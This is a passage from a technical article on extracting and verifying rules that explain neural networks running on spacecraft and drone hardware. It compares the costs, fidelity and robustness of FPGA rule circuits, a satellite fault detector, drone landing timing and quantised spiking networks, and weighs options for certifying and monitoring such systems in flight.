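| 16 | 77 | 30 | 77 | 183 | 1.7 points |
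| 32 | 109 | 30 | 119 | 215 | 1.3 points |
| 16 and 8 | 96 | 30 | 108 | 151 | 1.2 points |
| 32 and 16 | 144 | 30 | 172 | 255 | 1.6 points |
| 128 | 301 | 30 | 376 | 279 | 1.9 points |

The rules are slower than the four smaller students but faster than the largest. At the chip's 200 MHz, even the slowest circuit in the table takes less than two microseconds, so the difference would hardly matter to an alarm that decides ten times a second. The saving in multiplier blocks could matter much more on a crowded chip.

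Most of the saving in time comes from distillation. The Adult teacher, the 1.14-million-operation network from the earlier example, takes 40,305 cycles even after rounding to eight bits. A student with 16 hidden units takes 70 cycles in the paper's main comparison, and a rule circuit takes 151.

A second test used a smaller, low-power chip with only 20 multiplier blocks. A circuit with 29 rules took 156 cycles and drew 59 milliwatts. A student with just four hidden units took 61 cycles, drew 51 milliwatts and was about one percentage point more accurate. If both ran at the same clock speed, the rules would use three times as much energy per decision:

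(156 × 59) ÷ (61 × 51) ≈ 3.0

The rules needed 16 multiplier blocks and the student 18. The student has only 70 weights and biases, plus the coefficients of its four curves, while a single condition in a rule can have seven weights. Such rules may therefore be harder to read than the network they describe, and may also take more resources to run.

Some of the accuracy figures are also hard to reconcile. For the 128-unit student, the largest rule set covers 95.8% of test inputs and is right on 85.3% of them, which contributes 81.7 points to the student's total accuracy. The reported total is 82.0%, so the fallback tree would have to be right on only about 7% of the remaining inputs. This is implausible with two classes, because reversing the tree's answers would make it about 93% accurate. The covered and total figures probably come from different stages, such as before and after the removal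 of small weights. The mismatch doesn't affect the circuit costs, but it makes the exact loss of accuracy less certain.

### Fidelity, noise and new conditions

Gamal El-Din and colleagues report fidelity on MAGIC, a dataset from a gamma-ray telescope. They compare their rules with published results for ECLAIRE, an earlier extraction method:

| Method | Rules | Conditions per rule | Accuracy | Fidelity |
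| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ECLAIRE | 396 | 3.82 | 84.6% | 89.4% |
| Bern2Edge, low overlap penalty | 44 | 1.86 | 84.4% | 91.8% |
| Bern2Edge, higher overlap penalty | 24 | 1.87 | 82.8% | 94.6% |

Nine times fewer rules is an advantage, although each Bern2Edge condition can combine three inputs. The fidelity figures are harder to compare because the text describes Bern2Edge's as agreement with the underlying network, the student, whereas ECLAIRE's rules describe an ordinary ReLU network. The set with fewer rules also has higher fidelity, which is odd. That would make sense if the score counted only covered inputs, because a stricter selection tends to keep the safer rules.

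They also tested whether small measurement errors could change the rules' answers. The noise level c limits the error in each input to c times that input's standard deviation. For each of 2,485 test cases that a rule covered and classified correctly, they tried 20 random errors and separately tried to prove that no error within the limit could change the answer.

| Noise level c | Rule accuracy under random errors | Rules: answers proved stable | Student: answers proved stable | ReLU network: answers proved stable |
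| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 80.1% |
| 0.05 | 98.4% | 42.7% | 16.0% | 12.4% |
| 0.10 | 97.0% | 22.7% | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The rules' advantage comes partly from the proof methods. The range of one weighted sum is easy to calculate exactly, but estimates of a network's range become looser with each layer. So the networks may be stable in many cases where the method could not prove it.

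The test for the rules, as printed, can also miss cases where noise stops the original rule from firing. It counts an answer as stable if no rule with a different answer and equal or higher purity can fire within the noise limit. For example, at readings of 0.61 and 0.9, rule A sounds the alarm. If an error lowers the first reading to 0.59, rule A no longer applies and rule B gives no alarm. With evenly spread readings, B's purity is 87% and A's is 100%, so the printed test would still count the answer as stable. Unless the code also checks that the original rule still applies, the percentages for the rules may be too high.

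A separate experiment used census records to predict income. Gamal El-Din and colleagues trained the networks and extracted the rules on data from California in 2018, then tested them on three other states and on later years in California:

| Test data | Coverage | Accuracy on covered inputs | Total accuracy of rules and fallback | Student's accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, 2018 | 90.1% | 80.3% | 78.6% | 80.9% |
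| Three other states | 85.8% | 76.4% | 73.2% | 74.5% |
| California, later years | 90.2% | 78.7% | 77.2% | 79.8% |

Low coverage is a useful warning, but the paper is only partly right that failures caused by new conditions appear as measurable drops in coverage instead of silent errors. In the other states, the rules and the fallback were wrong on about 27 inputs in 100, and a rule covered about 20 of those 27. In later years, accuracy fell while coverage stayed almost the same. Normal coverage is therefore weak evidence that the rules still work. These tests measured accuracy, so they don't show whether the rules still agreed with the student.

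### A satellite's fault detector

Explanations other than rules have also been proposed for spacecraft. *On-board Telemetry Monitoring in Autonomous Satellites* (Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for labelling faults in reaction wheels, the spinning wheels that turn a satellite. Some of the researchers work at the European Space Agency (ESA), and the data came from one of its missions.

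Their detector is an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. It reads 16 successive samples from 16 sensor channels and has about two million parameters. It reproduces normal data well, so a large error suggests a fault. When the error exceeds a threshold, the system calculates a *peephole*, a short list of probabilities for possible types of fault or for the wheel responsible:

1. It reduces the numbers entering one layer of the network to 50.
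2. It calculates how well those 50 numbers fit each of 50 clusters found in earlier data.
3. It uses the share of each fault type in those clusters to estimate the type of the new fault.

The paper calls the extra computation "marginal" but gives no measurement of time, memory or energy. We can estimate the work from the sizes of the layers. Most of the two million parameters probably belong to the two large layers on either side of the network's narrow middle, so each would have about a million weights. Since the middle has 256 units, the layer being explained would have about 4,000 inputs.

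| Step | Estimated operations | Numbers to store |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reduce 4,000 numbers to 50 | 400,000 | 200,000 |
| Compare with 50 clusters | 255,000 | 127,500 |
| Convert to five fault types | 500 | 250 |

In the cluster step, each cluster has a 50 × 50 matrix, so one comparison takes about 2,550 multiplications and as many additions. Together, the three steps need about 656,000 operations and 1.3 MB, assuming four bytes per number. The network's two large layers alone would need about four million operations, and all its parameters would take up about 8 MB. The claim is therefore plausible on a computer like Perseverance's, but 1.3 MB would be a lot for a small microcontroller.

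The system runs this calculation only on flagged windows, and Capelli and colleagues set the threshold so that fewer than one normal window in 1,000 is flagged. The calculation therefore adds very little computation on average. During a real fault, however, the detector may flag every window, so the computer needs enough time to run both the network and the explanation for each one.

Capelli and colleagues tested the method mainly on artificial faults. It distinguished several types of fault well, but often identified the first wheel as faulty when the fault was in another, especially for constant offsets and sudden steps. They attribute this bias to the autoencoder. The peephole could also contribute, because it discards information before naming a wheel, and the experiment did not separate the two causes. An operator who trusted the label might switch off a healthy wheel.

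### Where a drone spends its time

Qian and colleagues did measure their landing system, NEUROSYMLAND, on the kind of computer a drone might carry. They fed it recorded images from a simulator in 100 trials on a Jetson Orin Nano with 8 GB of memory. The median times for one image were:

| Stage | Time | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Label the image and process the regions | 424.4 ms | 40.7% |
| Build the graph of objects and relations | 557.1 ms | 53.4% |
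| Apply the safety rules | 20.0 ms | 1.9% |
| Rank the landing sites | 41.8 ms | 4.0% |
| Total | 1,043.3 ms | 100% |

The rules alone take negligible time, but they can't run without the graph of facts, and the two stages together take 577 ms, or 55% of the total. Qian and colleagues' conclusion that symbolic reasoning adds negligible time therefore holds only for the rules. SafeUAV, a simpler system without such a graph, processed eight images a second but chose a safe site in only 47 of 72 simulated scenes, compared with 61 for NEUROSYMLAND.

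The system drew 12.3 watts, or about 12.8 joules per image. It used 5.6 GB of memory, roughly 22 times what Perseverance's main computer has. Qian and colleagues consider one update a second fast enough for judging a landing site. But they report median times, and a flight controller needs an upper limit. The standard deviation for building the graph was 72 ms, so some images will have taken noticeably longer.

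### Which network does the explanation describe?

Before a network flies, engineers may distill it, round its weights and compile it for another processor. Each step can change its outputs, so an explanation of either the original network or the onboard version may describe the other less well.

We can limit the total change if we know how often each step changes the answer. Suppose models 0, 1, 2 and so on up to k form a chain. If the first and last give different answers to an input, at least one neighbouring pair must also differ on that input. Otherwise all the answers would be equal. Over the same distribution of inputs, this gives:

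disagreement between models 0 and k ≤ sum of the disagreements between neighbours

For example, suppose that rules disagree with a student network on 8% of inputs, that rounding changes the student's answer on 1%, and that compilation changes it on 0.1%. The rules then disagree with the network that runs on board on at most 9.1% of inputs. If the student also disagrees with its teacher on 5%, the rules disagree with the teacher on between 3% and 13%. The minimum occurs if the teacher agrees with the rules on every input where it differs from the student.

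A large uncertainty in any one term makes the whole sum uncertain. For the Adult data, the teacher and the student in Bern2Edge's main comparison are both 84.6% accurate, so they could differ on anywhere from 0% to 30.8% of inputs. Gamal El-Din and colleagues measured one later step directly. When they replaced the activation curves of a 256-unit student with tables of 50 values and drew straight lines between the values, the answer changed on only 0.08% of inputs. Using the nearest stored value instead changed it on 4.78%.

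García Gener and Rollón de Pinedo (2026), in *SNN-MLIR*, test the effects of rounding and compilation more closely. Their compiler turns spiking networks, whose units send on/off signals over a series of time steps, into C programs for small processors. They compared every output unit at every time step with a recorded run of the original network:

| Network | Number format | Spikes, compiled | Spikes, original | Mismatches | Matching outputs |
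| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oxford | 32-bit floating point | 329 | 329 | 0 of 20,000 | 100% |
| Oxford | 8-bit integer | 328 | 329 | 83 of 20,000 | 99.585% |
| snnTorch | 32-bit floating point | 178 | 178 | 0 of 250 | 100% |
| snnTorch | 8-bit integer | 180 | 178 | 20 of 250 | 92.0% |

Compilation changed nothing in these runs, so rounding to integers caused all of the mismatches. The 8-bit versions produced the same mismatches on a desktop processor and a small RISC-V processor. An engineer could therefore test the integer version on the ground with some confidence that the flight processor would give the same answers.

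The 99.585% match is less impressive than it looks because spikes are rare in the Oxford network, so a program that never produced a spike would still match 98.4% of the outputs. With 83 mismatches and a net loss of one spike, the integer version must have missed 42 of the original spikes (12.8%) and added 41 where the original had none. The snnTorch version missed nine of 178 (5.1%), despite its lower overall score. Some of the missed spikes may only have moved by a time step, and the mismatch count doesn't measure how often the network's final decision changed.

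Both programs were small enough for modest hardware. The code took about 12.6 KB, and the weights and working data took 114 KB for one network and 173 KB for the other. The simplest way to keep disagreements from adding up is to use the final integer version as the reference network and extract the rules from it. Designers must then repeat the extraction whenever they change the rounding or the weights.

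After launch, radiation can cause an explanation to stop matching its network. Antunes and Podobas explain that many FPGAs store their circuit layout in memory. A particle that flips a bit there can silently change the circuit until the system rewrites that memory. Engineers protect against this by rewriting the memory regularly and by running three copies of a circuit and taking the majority answer. Both measures use resources that an explanation could otherwise use.

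### What a flight requirement asks for

In 2005, Taylor and Darrah worked on extracting rules to verify flight-control networks, as part of NASA-related research. Whether such rules can serve as evidence depends partly on whether the network is still learning. Zhang and Li (2019), in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software*, note that engineers can analyse a network before use if its weights then stay fixed. A network that continues to learn needs verification during operation. NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System used training both before and during operation. The satellite that learned to find the Moon shows that training during operation now matters in orbit too.

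A requirement may also concern a whole manoeuvre instead of one decision. *Certifying Guidance & Control Networks* (2024), by Origer, Izzo and colleagues, mostly at ESA, gives an example for landing on an asteroid. The controller must bring the spacecraft to within 5 m of an altitude of 1 km, at a relative speed of no more than 15 m/s. It must meet the speed limit in at least 95% of scenarios when the spacecraft's mass is uncertain by 5%.

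High fidelity to the network would not establish this, because a landing involves many decisions and each one changes the next state. Simulation can test the 95% figure directly. If 59 independent simulated landings all succeeded, we could say with 95% confidence that the success rate was at least 95%, provided the simulations matched the real conditions. Origer and colleagues argue that simulations alone may still be insufficient for certification, because they don't show how the network will behave in a state it has never seen. Their alternative uses formulas that approximate how small initial errors affect the final state. It gives more insight near the planned path, but they acknowledge that the limits of the region where the formulas work are also estimates.

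The example from Origer and colleagues is an illustration, and designers do not have to follow it. A project would have to take its obligations from the current documents of EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and ECSS, the body that writes European space standards. General industrial standards may offer little help. Zhang and Li found that IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, highly recommended formal methods for the most critical systems, but that the version current in 2019 did not recommend AI techniques and so did not apply to neural networks.

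### Three ways to divide the work

Proving rules on the ground before flight suits a network whose weights will not change. The search for a proof can take hours, but the spacecraft only has to store the rules and test whether the current input falls within one of them. Gopinath and colleagues proved 3,600 rules for the collision-avoidance network. Each rule has an upper and a lower limit for each of five inputs, so the full set contains 36,000 numbers, or 144 KB at four bytes each. A 200 MHz processor that made one comparison per cycle could test them all in 0.18 ms. The proof applies only to the exact network that the verifier examined, so the spacecraft should at least compare a checksum of its weights with the one recorded on the ground.

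**Checking a certificate on board** makes more sense if the network learns in flight. If the weights have not changed, a checksum gives most of the same assurance and takes almost no resources. After each update, the spacecraft could send its new weights to the ground, where a large computer would search for a proof and send back the certificate. A network with two million weights would have to send down about 8 MB each time. The certificate may be much larger. If every branch of a proof needs 1,000 multipliers of eight bytes, a proof with 1,000 branches takes 8 MB, but one with a million branches takes 8 GB. The checker's running time is easy to predict, and it could use little memory by processing one branch at a time, but the ground station would still have to transmit the full 8 GB.

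**Running the rules beside the network and logging disagreements** takes a little time on every input but saves a great deal of storage. On the machine that is normal 95% of the time, the alarm rules disagree with the network on 1.25% of readings. At ten readings a second, that makes 10,800 records, or 0.35 MB, a day, compared with 27.6 MB for a full log. The system should also count all its decisions, so that engineers can calculate the rate of disagreement, and keep a random sample of the cases where the two agree. Keeping one in 1,000 of those cases would add about 28 KB a day.

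A rising rate of disagreement between the rules and the network is a reason to investigate, but it has several possible causes. The machine may have entered a state where the rules were always poor, a sensor may have failed, or radiation may have altered the network. A steady rate doesn't rule out a problem, because both can make the same mistake.

Proved rules make these disagreements much easier to interpret. Rule B can differ from a healthy alarm network, so a mismatch with it doesn't necessarily mean that anything has changed. Rule A is proved to match the network, apart from rounding very close to its limits. If both readings are clearly above 0.6 and the network doesn't raise the alarm, something on board has changed since the proof. The eight proved rules for the alarm cover 84% of evenly spread readings, and on those readings they could detect faults as well as explain the network's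 output.
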